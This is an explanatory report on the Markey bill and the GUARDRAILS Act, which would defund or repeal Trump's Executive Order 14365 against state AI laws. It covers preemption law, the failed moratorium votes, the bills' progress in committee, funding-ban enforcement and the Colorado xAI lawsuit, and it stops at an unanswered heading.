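# Congressional bills to block Trump's executive order against state AI laws

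## The executive order and the votes in Congress that came before it

The States' Right to Regulate AI Act (S. 3557, the Markey bill) and the GUARDRAILS Act (H.R. 8031 and S. 4216) are bills in Congress that would stop federal agencies from carrying out Executive Order 14365, President Donald Trump's December 11, 2025 order against state laws on artificial intelligence. The Markey bill, from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would bar federal spending on the order. The GUARDRAILS Act would do the same and also repeal the order.

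Congress has never passed a general law on AI, so states have passed their own. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that by June 2025, state legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures. Some of these laws deal with faked sexual images or political advertisements, others with discrimination by automated systems or with what companies must disclose. The administration and much of the technology industry want one national rule instead. They asked Congress for it twice in 2025, without success, before Trump issued the order.

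### Preemption, and what an executive order can do

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that a federal statute or regulation can preempt state law expressly, through language that overrides it, or by implication. An earlier edition, *Federal Preemption* (2019), divides implied preemption into two kinds. Field preemption occurs where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state rules. Conflict preemption occurs where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

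Preemption requires a federal law that overrides the state law. Congress makes federal law by statute, and agencies make it by regulation, within the powers that a statute gives them. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Some orders have legal force because a statute gives the president the relevant power, but this one cites no statute that lets a president set aside state AI laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) concluded that the order lacks the force of law and is not self-executing, so agencies have to act before it has any effect. The law firm Reed Smith advised companies to keep complying with state AI laws, which stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

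*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes two opponents of the order. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that "only Congress can preempt state laws", and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states". Givens's statement is slightly too strong, because a valid agency regulation can also preempt state laws, and two sections of the order try that route. But the order's first section describes it as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists", and none existed a year later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), published on November 29, lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a ...".

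### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The first attempt to block state AI laws by statute was a moratorium, a temporary ban on states enforcing them. House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax and spending package moved by reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, except laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican whose vote against the package would have defeated it, wrote on June 3 that she would have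 voted no had she known the AI section was there.

This text would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, listed provisions that would have become unenforceable. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the measure, but her list is specific. It includes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, California's requirement that developers disclose their training data, the right to opt out of automated profiling in 17 states' privacy laws, and Maryland's rules for its own agencies' purchases of AI. Deepfake victims would have lost their right to sue, though criminal penalties would have remained.

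On June 5, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, changed the ban into a funding condition that required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted money from the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. About 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Commerce Committee, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

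Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law protecting performers from AI copies of their voices. The compromise cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that took a share of $500 million in new BEAD money (full text in Congressional Record, 2025). A state that took the new money and then enforced its AI laws risked losing more than its share, because the clause on recovering funds covered "grant funds awarded" without limiting them to the new $500 million. General laws on child online safety, deceptive practices or a person's likeness could stay in force if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

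The deal collapsed within hours. Cruz told the Senate that "the other side backed out", withdrew the compromise, and suggested that the chamber adopt Blackburn's rival amendment by voice vote, since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. Blackburn asked for a roll call anyway. Her amendment read, in full, "Strike section 40012." She argued that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy or digital likenesses, and that the states had done so. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against it. The vote came early on Tuesday, July 1, according to Axios (2025), though the Congressional Record lists it under June 30, the day the sitting began.

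Accounts differ on whose amendment it was. The Record lists Blackburn and Cantwell. Senator Markey's office (2026) credits Markey, Cantwell and Blackburn, and Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) adds Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The committee release explains most of the difference. Cantwell first filed the amendment with Markey on June 30, then filed the same text with Blackburn, and the second version reached the floor.

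Opponents of preemption have cited the 99 votes ever since, but the number probably overstates support for their position. The 99 included Cruz and other Republicans who, by his account, would have carried the five-year version "easily" that same night. The vote showed that almost no senator would defend the ten-year ban once the compromise had fallen through, but not that 99 senators rejected preemption in principle. The Senate then passed the package 51 to 50, the House agreed on July 3, and Trump signed it without the moratorium on July 4, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

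### The attempt through the defense bill

The second attempt used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which attracts unrelated riders because Congress treats it as a bill it must pass. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, said that House leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump backed the idea online the next evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Senator Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who would later lead the effort to repeal the order, called it "a poison pill". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), which reported these statements, also reported that a draft executive order was already circulating while the White House was still asking Congress for a statute. The draft included a litigation task force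 and funding restrictions for states with "onerous" laws.

By December 2, Scalise had conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but promised to look at "other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the provision. The armed services committees released their final text without it on December 7, and Trump announced the coming order straight afterwards. *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order on Preempting State AI Regulation* (2025) described the announcement as a plan to bypass Congress. The House passed the defense bill on December 10, and Trump signed the order the next day. The Senate approved the defense bill on December 17, the same day Markey introduced a bill in response to the order.

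News reports of the signing, including The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*, said that Congress had "twice declined" to preempt state AI laws. That is fair, but the first refusal carries more weight because it was a recorded vote on a printed text. The second time, negotiators left the idea out and neither chamber voted on it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted at the time that the wording remained unclear.

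### What the order directs

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, is three pages long. Section 2 sets a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and agencies are to measure every state law against it. Later sections assign tasks. The dates below count from the signing on December 11, 2025.

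| Section | Who must act | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | March 11, 2026 | Publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state AI laws |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information | March 11, 2026 | Issue a notice setting conditions on remaining BEAD money |
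| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | None | Assess whether they may attach AI conditions to discretionary grants |
| 6 | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard |
| 7 | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Issue a policy statement on AI and deception |
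| 8 | The president's AI and science advisers | None | Draft a preemption bill for Congress |

The "sole responsibility" of the task force in section 3 is to challenge in court state AI laws that are inconsistent with the section 2 policy. A judge cannot strike down a law for that inconsistency alone. The government has to show that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that an existing federal regulation preempts it, or that it is unlawful on some other ground. According to the insurance trade publication IA Magazine, the failed moratorium would have changed the law that judges apply if enacted, but the order gives the Justice Department no new powers and makes no state law easier to defeat.

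The Commerce list of "onerous" state laws in section 4 has no legal effect itself, but other parts of the order depend on it. The order defines "onerous" only as conflicting with the policy in section 2. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Colorado had reason to expect to be on the list, because section 1 singles out the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination and suggests that it could force models to produce false results. A 2026 staff memo for the Colorado General Assembly noted this mention.

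Under section 5, the BEAD notice must make a listed state ineligible for non-deployment funds, the part of its BEAD allocation not spent on building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The Senate had removed a larger version of this funding condition in July, but the order's version is not backed by a statute. The administration had floated the same idea that month in its AI Action Plan. Section 5(b) reaches further by telling agencies to work out whether they can reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs. Conflicting laws include any that the task force has "challenged", whether or not the challenge succeeds, so a state could have to choose between its law and its grants even while it is winning in court.

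The Constitution's Spending Clause limits that choice. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, conditions on federal grants must be unambiguous, relate to the program's purpose, and not be so coercive that they dictate state policy. One obvious objection a state could raise is that a broadband grant is not related closely enough to its AI law.

Sections 6 and 7 of the order seek to preempt state laws through federal agencies. The FCC must decide whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules. A valid regulation of that kind could displace state disclosure laws, but the FCC regulates communications, and Mondaq's analysis argues that any AI standard would need a clear connection to communications services. The FTC must issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state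 laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory seems to be that a developer cannot obey a state law requiring it to falsify an answer without deceiving customers in breach of federal law. But a policy statement is not a binding rule, and on Mondaq's reading it cannot preempt anything by itself. A state attorney general could go on enforcing the law, though a company being sued could cite the statement in court.

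Under Section 8, the president's advisers are to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy. Section 8(b) exempts otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (other than generally applicable permitting reforms), and on a state's own procurement and use of AI, and it leaves room for other topics. These exemptions apply only to the draft bill, which the order calls "the legislative recommendation". The Spokesman-Review, in a common misreading, described them as carve-outs that allow states to pass such laws. Sections 3, 4 and 5 contain no similar exemptions, so the task force may sue over a chatbot law written to protect children, and Commerce may list the law and withhold broadband money because of it. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the administration would leave child-safety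 laws alone, as Lau and colleagues reported, but a state could not hold officials to that assurance about how they would use their discretion. Section 9(c) provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government, so a state in court would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute.

Section 9(b) says the whole order must be carried out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Executive orders routinely include similar language. It means that an agency cannot use this order to justify withholding money that a statute requires it to pay, and that agencies can carry out the order only while Congress leaves money available for it.

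## The bills, their sponsors and their progress in Congress

All the bills against the order contain a funding prohibition, a sentence that forbids using federal money for a named purpose. The GUARDRAILS Act also has a repeal clause, which would cancel the order. No Republican helped introduce any of the bills, and in June 2026 all were still in the committees that first received them.

### The texts side by side

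The *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), Senator Markey's bill, has one operative sentence, which bars the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order. The bill identifies the order by title and date.

The GUARDRAILS Act's full name is the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), the order "shall have no force or effect", and agencies could not spend federal funds to "implement, administer, enforce, or carry out" it. The U.S. Senate's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) has the same operative sentence. Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president, so matching versions save a round of negotiation.

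| | Markey bill | GUARDRAILS Act (House) | GUARDRAILS Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | S. 3557 | H.R. 8031 | S. 4216 |
| Introduced | December 17, 2025 | March 20, 2026 | March 26, 2026 |
| Lead sponsor | Ed Markey (D-Massachusetts) | Don Beyer (D-Virginia) | Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) |
| Cosponsors at introduction | 10 | 33 | 5 |
| Republicans among them | None | None | None |
| Funding prohibition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
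| Repeal clause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Committee | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce; Judiciary | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

The main difference between the bills is that the GUARDRAILS Act would repeal the order. Its words "carry out" probably add little to "implement". The Markey bill would leave the order in place but without funding, so a later Congress could revive it by lifting the funding ban.

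None of the bills would regulate AI. The bill-tracking site Legisletter describes the House bill, H.R. 8031, as a repeal with no replacement framework, new regulator, exceptions or transition period.

Democrats had already used the same wording against other Trump orders. The Congressional Record for December 17, 2025, the day Markey introduced the AI bill, includes an amendment from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, against two orders that removed federal employees from union bargaining. Like the later GUARDRAILS Act, the amendment combined a repeal clause with a ban on funding.

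### Who sponsored them

Senator Markey's office listed ten cosponsors of his bill in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025): Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla of California, Cory Booker of New Jersey, Peter Welch and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, Ron Wyden of Oregon, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Dick Durbin of Illinois. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the other nine are Democrats. Legisletter's *S. 3557* (2026), last updated on April 21, still showed ten cosponsors.

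Schatz had acted first. On December 12, 2025, the day after the signing, he promised "a full repeal of this order in the coming days" in his office's *Schatz Statement On Trump Order Banning States From Regulating AI*, but the Senate bill came fifteen weeks later. According to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, a Schatz spokesperson said in December that the senator was already working with Beyer.

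By then the White House had published a National AI Policy Framework that again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Murphy's office, presented the Senate bill partly as a response to the framework. In *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*, from Senator Markey's office, Markey responded to the framework by asking Congress to pass his own bill.

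Schatz's five original cosponsors were Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, all Democrats. None of them had sponsored the Markey bill. Schatz and Markey did not sponsor each other's bills, although both sit on the Commerce Committee. Together, the two Senate bills started with 17 sponsors out of the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus.

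That number surely understates Democratic support, because members often vote for bills they did not sponsor. Maria Cantwell, who led the Commerce Committee Democrats against the 2025 moratorium, is on neither list.

The first four cosponsors of Beyer's House bill were Ted Lieu, Doris Matsui and Sara Jacobs of California and April McClain Delaney of Maryland. The official text names 29 others, including Ro Khanna of California, Bill Foster of Illinois and Rick Larsen of Washington. One of the 33, Eleanor Holmes Norton, could not vote on final passage because she was the delegate for the District of Columbia. At least one more member joined later. Legisletter listed 34 cosponsors, all Democrats, around June 2026, though its summary of the bill put the number at 35.

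The absence of Republicans is harder to explain than it would be for most Democratic bills, because Republican senators voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium in July 2025 and several Republican governors opposed the order. Axios reported in December that many Republicans in Congress accepted state regulation while no federal standard existed, but judged them unlikely to support these bills. The most likely reason is that the moratorium vote let Republicans defend state law without opposing Trump by name, which a vote to cancel his own order would not.

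### Stuck in committee

The Senate sent both of its bills to the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, decides which bills get a hearing, and he had spent the summer of 2025 trying to pass the moratorium on state AI laws. In the House, H.R. 8031 went to the Judiciary Committee and to Energy and Commerce, whose Republicans had drafted the ten-year moratorium. According to Legisletter, six of the 54 members of Energy and Commerce and two of the 42 on Judiciary had cosponsored the bill.

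As of June 2026, the latest action on each of the three bills was its referral to committee. *S. 3557 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an entry on the tracking site PolicySoup, listed no hearings or other committee work on the Markey bill.

House members can get around a hostile committee chair with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor once 218 members sign it. On December 11, 2025, the day Trump signed the AI order, such a petition led to a House vote on a bill to nullify one of his union orders, which Warner's amendment also covered. The bill passed 231 to 195, with 20 Republicans in favor. Beyer would have needed fewer Republicans, because Democrats were only a few seats short of a majority, but H.R. 8031 had not attracted any. The Senate also has a discharge procedure, but it rarely works when the majority leader is opposed.

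### The votes a separate bill would need

Passing the bills on the floor would be harder than getting them out of committee. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on a bill until 60 senators vote to end it. Republicans held 53 seats in this Congress, so ending debate would require 13 Republican votes even if the entire Democratic caucus voted in favor. The House requires only a simple majority, which is 218 if all 435 members vote.

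Trump would almost certainly veto a bill that cancelled or defunded the order. An override takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 20 Republican senators and roughly 75 Republican representatives would have to join them.

A margin like the Senate's 99-1 vote against the moratorium would meet all these thresholds in that chamber, but senators did not have to overrule the president directly in that vote, as they would in a veto override.

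### The appropriations amendment

By the day the bill was introduced, Senator Markey had also filed it as an amendment to the Senate's appropriations package, and he promised to push for a vote "as part of any appropriations legislation", according to his office.

An amendment to a funding bill has several advantages over a separate bill. It does not need approval from Cruz's committee. The funding bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican leaders have to win over at least seven members of the Democratic caucus, who can ask for something in return. The amendment might not even need its own vote, because negotiators can put the wording into the final text. To block it, the president would have to veto the whole bill, which may shut down part of the government.

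House and Senate rules favor a funding prohibition over a repeal clause in appropriations bills. They generally forbid members from using these bills to change permanent law, but allow them to limit how agencies use the money in them. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, took this approach in two amendments printed in the Congressional Record on December 17. One would have barred the use of money in the package to rescind a federal land conservation rule, or to issue "a substantially similar rule". Markey's bill covers all federal funds and has no end date, but it names only one order and does not mention similar ones. A version of his bill that complied with the appropriations rules would probably cover only the money in that year's bill, and Congress would have to renew it every year.

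The funding prohibition was proposed for H.R. 4016, the defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2026. Senate leaders planned to expand the bill into a package through a substitute amendment from Susan Collins, who chairs the Appropriations Committee. Other senators' amendments to the substitute show that it included money for the Justice Department, which runs the AI Litigation Task Force. The prohibition would therefore have applied to one of the main agencies carrying out the order.

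The Congressional Record prints filed amendments with the note "ordered to lie on the table", which means that the text is available but a senator must still call it up during debate on the bill before it can get a vote. The Record's index entry *MARKEY, EDWARD J. (a Senator from Massachusetts)* shows that Markey filed several amendments to H.R. 4016 between December 16 and 18. The two printed for December 17 deal with homelessness grants and public broadcasting.

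Markey's AI amendment never got a vote because the Senate never began voting on amendments to H.R. 4016. PolicySoup's *H.R. 4016 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists 184 amendments, but the last action it records for the bill, as of June 2026, is a motion to begin considering it. Two accounts published on January 7, Casper's *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) and *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026) from Senator Welch's office, still reported that the Senate expected to take up the appropriations legislation within days.

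Congress returned to spending in January 2026, but through other bills. In the Congressional Record (2026) for January 12, a senator urged colleagues to meet a January 30 deadline by passing a package that the House had already approved. Markey's December amendment did not carry over to these bills, because an amendment belongs to the bill for which a senator files it.

The new spending bills dealt with AI as a subject of research. Lennett (2026) reported in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers largely rejected the administration's proposed science cuts and supported AI research, technical standards and shared research infrastructure. A partial government shutdown began anyway. The January bills evidently did not defund the order, since Schatz and Beyer introduced bills to do so in March, when Markey was still asking Congress to pass the December bill.

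The next opportunity to add a funding prohibition came with the spending bills for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. On May 13, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill providing $77.3 billion for the Commerce and Justice Departments and several science agencies in a 32-28 party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). This bill is the natural place for a prohibition because Commerce lists the "onerous" state laws and controls the BEAD money, while Justice brings the lawsuits. With the same members voting, Democrats would have needed three Republicans to add one in committee, since two would have produced a 30-30 tie and an amendment fails on a tie.

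### No fast track for executive orders

The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, gives Congress a quicker way to overturn recent agency rules. Members can introduce a resolution disapproving a rule, 30 senators can force it out of committee, and the Senate can pass it by simple majority. Even a minority party can therefore get a vote. On December 18, 2025, a resolution against a Health and Human Services rule reached the Senate floor this way and failed 50 to 50 (*Congressional Record*, *Daily Digest*, 2025).

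The Congressional Review Act does not cover executive orders, because it applies to rules that agencies issue and the president is not an agency. It could apply to some agency actions under the order. If the FCC adopted a disclosure standard that overrode state law, for example, senators could force a vote on overturning it. They would have to challenge each rule separately, and a resolution that passed would still face a veto.

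Another law lets members force votes to end a national emergency, but Trump did not declare one in this order. Congress can therefore cancel the whole order only through ordinary legislation.

### The end of this Congress and the midterm elections

Any of the three bills that has not become law will lapse when the 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. A sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which will get a new number, and gather cosponsors again. The bills are short enough that redrafting them is no obstacle. Schatz, the lead sponsor of the Senate repeal bill, can reintroduce it because his term runs until January 2029. The Markey bill will lose at least one of its original supporters, Durbin, who did not run for reelection.

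The elections of November 3, 2026 affect the bills mainly by deciding which party controls the House. That party chooses the committee chairs, sets the floor schedule and writes the first draft of the House's spending bills. A Democratic majority could pass a successor to H.R. 8031 without a discharge petition. It could also put a funding prohibition into the Commerce and Justice bill from the start, so the Senate and the White House would have to bargain to remove it. Under a Republican majority, a new bill would face the same obstacles as H.R. 8031.

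A Democratic Senate majority would take the Commerce Committee away from Cruz, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass a repeal. Their caucus went into the elections with 47 seats, and even a gain of ten would leave it short of the 60 votes needed to end debate. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. For the next two years, a funding prohibition in a spending bill that Trump needs to sign has a better chance than a separate repeal, and the House is the easiest place to start such a prohibition.

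## What the order has done and what the bills would stop

A year after Trump signed the order, agencies had carried out only part of it. The Justice Department had set up its task force, joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and supported another. The Commerce Department had missed its deadlines. Either bill would stop work that agencies do only because the order requires it. Neither bill would likely have kept the Justice Department out of its main case, against Colorado, because the department joined that case under a 1964 civil rights law.

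### How a funding prohibition binds officials

A ban on spending covers nearly everything an agency does, because Congress pays its staff's salaries. If no federal money may go toward implementing the order, officials cannot work on it in paid hours, even on tasks that cost nothing extra, such as drafting a complaint. They also cannot volunteer, because federal law bars agencies from accepting unpaid work except in emergencies.

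The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending money that Congress has not made available. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, applies the act to funding prohibitions because it treats the amount available for a forbidden purpose as zero. An agency that breaks the act must report the violation to Congress and the president, and it can suspend or dismiss those responsible. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

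Enforcement is weaker than those penalties suggest. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and runs the task force that the bills would defund. GAO's findings do not bind the executive branch. In 2011 GAO concluded that the White House science office had broken a funding ban by meeting with Chinese officials. The Justice Department had already advised the office that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to diplomacy, and no prosecution followed.

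A state would have a better chance in court. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let people facing marijuana charges ask judges to halt their prosecutions, because Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. A state that the task force sued could make a similar argument, but the ruling binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states but not Colorado. The state would also have to prove that the lawsuit implements the order, which could be difficult.

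### What a repeal clause adds

If the GUARDRAILS Act cancelled the order, officials could no longer cite it as a reason to act, or government lawyers present it to judges as current national policy. The cancellation would also outlast any funding ban that Congress had to renew every year.

In practice, though, the repeal clause adds less than the word "repeal" implies. The order gave agencies no new powers, so repealing it would take none away. The clause has no penalty of its own, and an official who ignored it would face penalties under the Antideficiency Act only because of the funding prohibition in the same sentence. Trump could also give the Attorney General the same instructions in a memo or a phone call.

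### The task force and the Commerce list

The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before the order's deadline. The founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), draws members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the department's leadership. It copies the task force's mission from the order and cites no other authority, so either bill would shut the task force down. But its lawyers would keep their jobs, and the department could assign them to challenge the same state laws from their usual offices.

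In November the department created another AI group. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Policing misuse is different from suing states. If the group took on state laws, a funding prohibition would apply only if someone could show that it was carrying out the December 2025 order.

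The Commerce Department was supposed to publish its list of "onerous" state laws by March 11. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that under the order, Commerce first identifies laws and then refers them to the task force. Commerce had published nothing by April 29, and a Broadband Breakfast article of November 29 did not include a list among the main federal attempts to override state AI laws. Either bill would stop this work. No statute calls for such a list, so officials would struggle to describe it as anything other than implementing the order.

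### The broadband money

The notice denying states on the Commerce list their non-deployment funds, the money left over from the BEAD broadband program, was also due on March 11. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put those funds at about $20 billion. On June 30 Arielle Roth, who runs the program as head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), told a House subcommittee that "no final decision" had been made on the notice. She promised guidance on the money "this summer".

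On September 3 NTIA invited states to propose more construction, for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roughly $21 billion remained, and NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day the agency said that this guidance would not come right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of the month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still asking for it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

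So far the delay has kept non-deployment funds from every state, whether or not it regulates AI. Either bill would stop NTIA from writing the order's AI condition into the guidance, but a ban on implementing the order would not require the agency to issue the guidance or release the money.

NTIA might also claim that its authority over BEAD lets it impose an AI condition without the order. It has already attached other disputed conditions to the program. In November, California accepted $1.4 billion for broadband construction over the objections of consumer advocates, who feared the terms would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law and other telecom rules. The state said it still wanted to enforce its rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). That dispute concerns telecom law, and neither bill would affect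 it.

### Other grants, the FCC and the FTC

The order set no deadline for agencies to assess AI conditions on their discretionary grants. As of mid-June, the White House had given no indication of withholding money from any state over an AI law, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The bills would stop agencies from making these assessments under the order. An agency whose grant statute lets it choose conditions could still try to impose an AI condition on its own initiative.

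The FCC has no deadline on an AI disclosure standard until Commerce publishes its list. If either bill became law before the commission adopted a standard, it would stop staff from working on one under the order. If the commission adopted a standard first, a company could cite it in court against a state disclosure law without the FCC's help. The GUARDRAILS Act would cancel the order but not a rule that an agency had already adopted, so Congress would need separate legislation to remove the rule.

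The FTC was due to issue its policy statement on AI and deception by March 11. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) covered a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Broadband Breakfast's November article also referred to a "proposed" agency statement. Both descriptions fit the FTC statement. If they refer to it, the commission had a draft but no final version almost nine months after the deadline. The bills would stop the FTC from working on the statement under the order, but the commission could still finish it under its existing power to explain how it interprets the federal ban on deceptive practices.

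The White House has largely completed the order's last task, a proposal for Congress, by publishing its National AI Policy Framework in March. A ban on funding would come too late to stop the proposal, and the Constitution in any case gives the president the power to recommend legislation.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, applied to AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance or similar opportunities. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in outcomes between groups. Companies that used them also had to assess their effects at least once a year and report any discrimination to the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

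xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, interfered with interstate commerce, and denied due process and equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. This was the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

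The department made two claims, both under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first as a claim that the law "compels discrimination". The department argues that a company could be liable for a statistical disparity it never intended, so it would have to adjust its system with race or sex in mind. The complaint gives the example of a hiring tool that mostly picks applicants from minority zip codes. To correct the disparity, the developer would have to make the tool more favorable to white applicants and, because the number of jobs is fixed, less favorable to others.

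The second claim concerns the law's exemption for AI systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption authorizes companies to discriminate. It did not argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce, although that is the first ground the order lists for the task force to use.

On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause that all sides had requested. Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the law. Colorado apparently could not pursue those violations later either. The judge's wording is not limited to xAI, although Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as a promise not to enforce the law against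 xAI. The pause also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

Colorado did pass a compromise bill, which AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) identifies as SB 26-189, and by July 13 Sequeira was describing the original rules as repealed. Colorado had been retreating from the law for some time before the Justice Department filed. Polis had reservations when he signed it, the legislature postponed it in August 2025, and in March 2026 a working group that he convened proposed dropping the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land noted that no legislator had introduced the proposal by the day the department filed. The filing may still have hastened the repeal.

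The case remains open. Under the April order, xAI can request an injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts rules for the law or its replacement. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on November 16, shows no such request and no ruling on whether the law was constitutional. The only entries since April concern a lawyer's withdrawal.

### Would the Markey bill have barred the filing?

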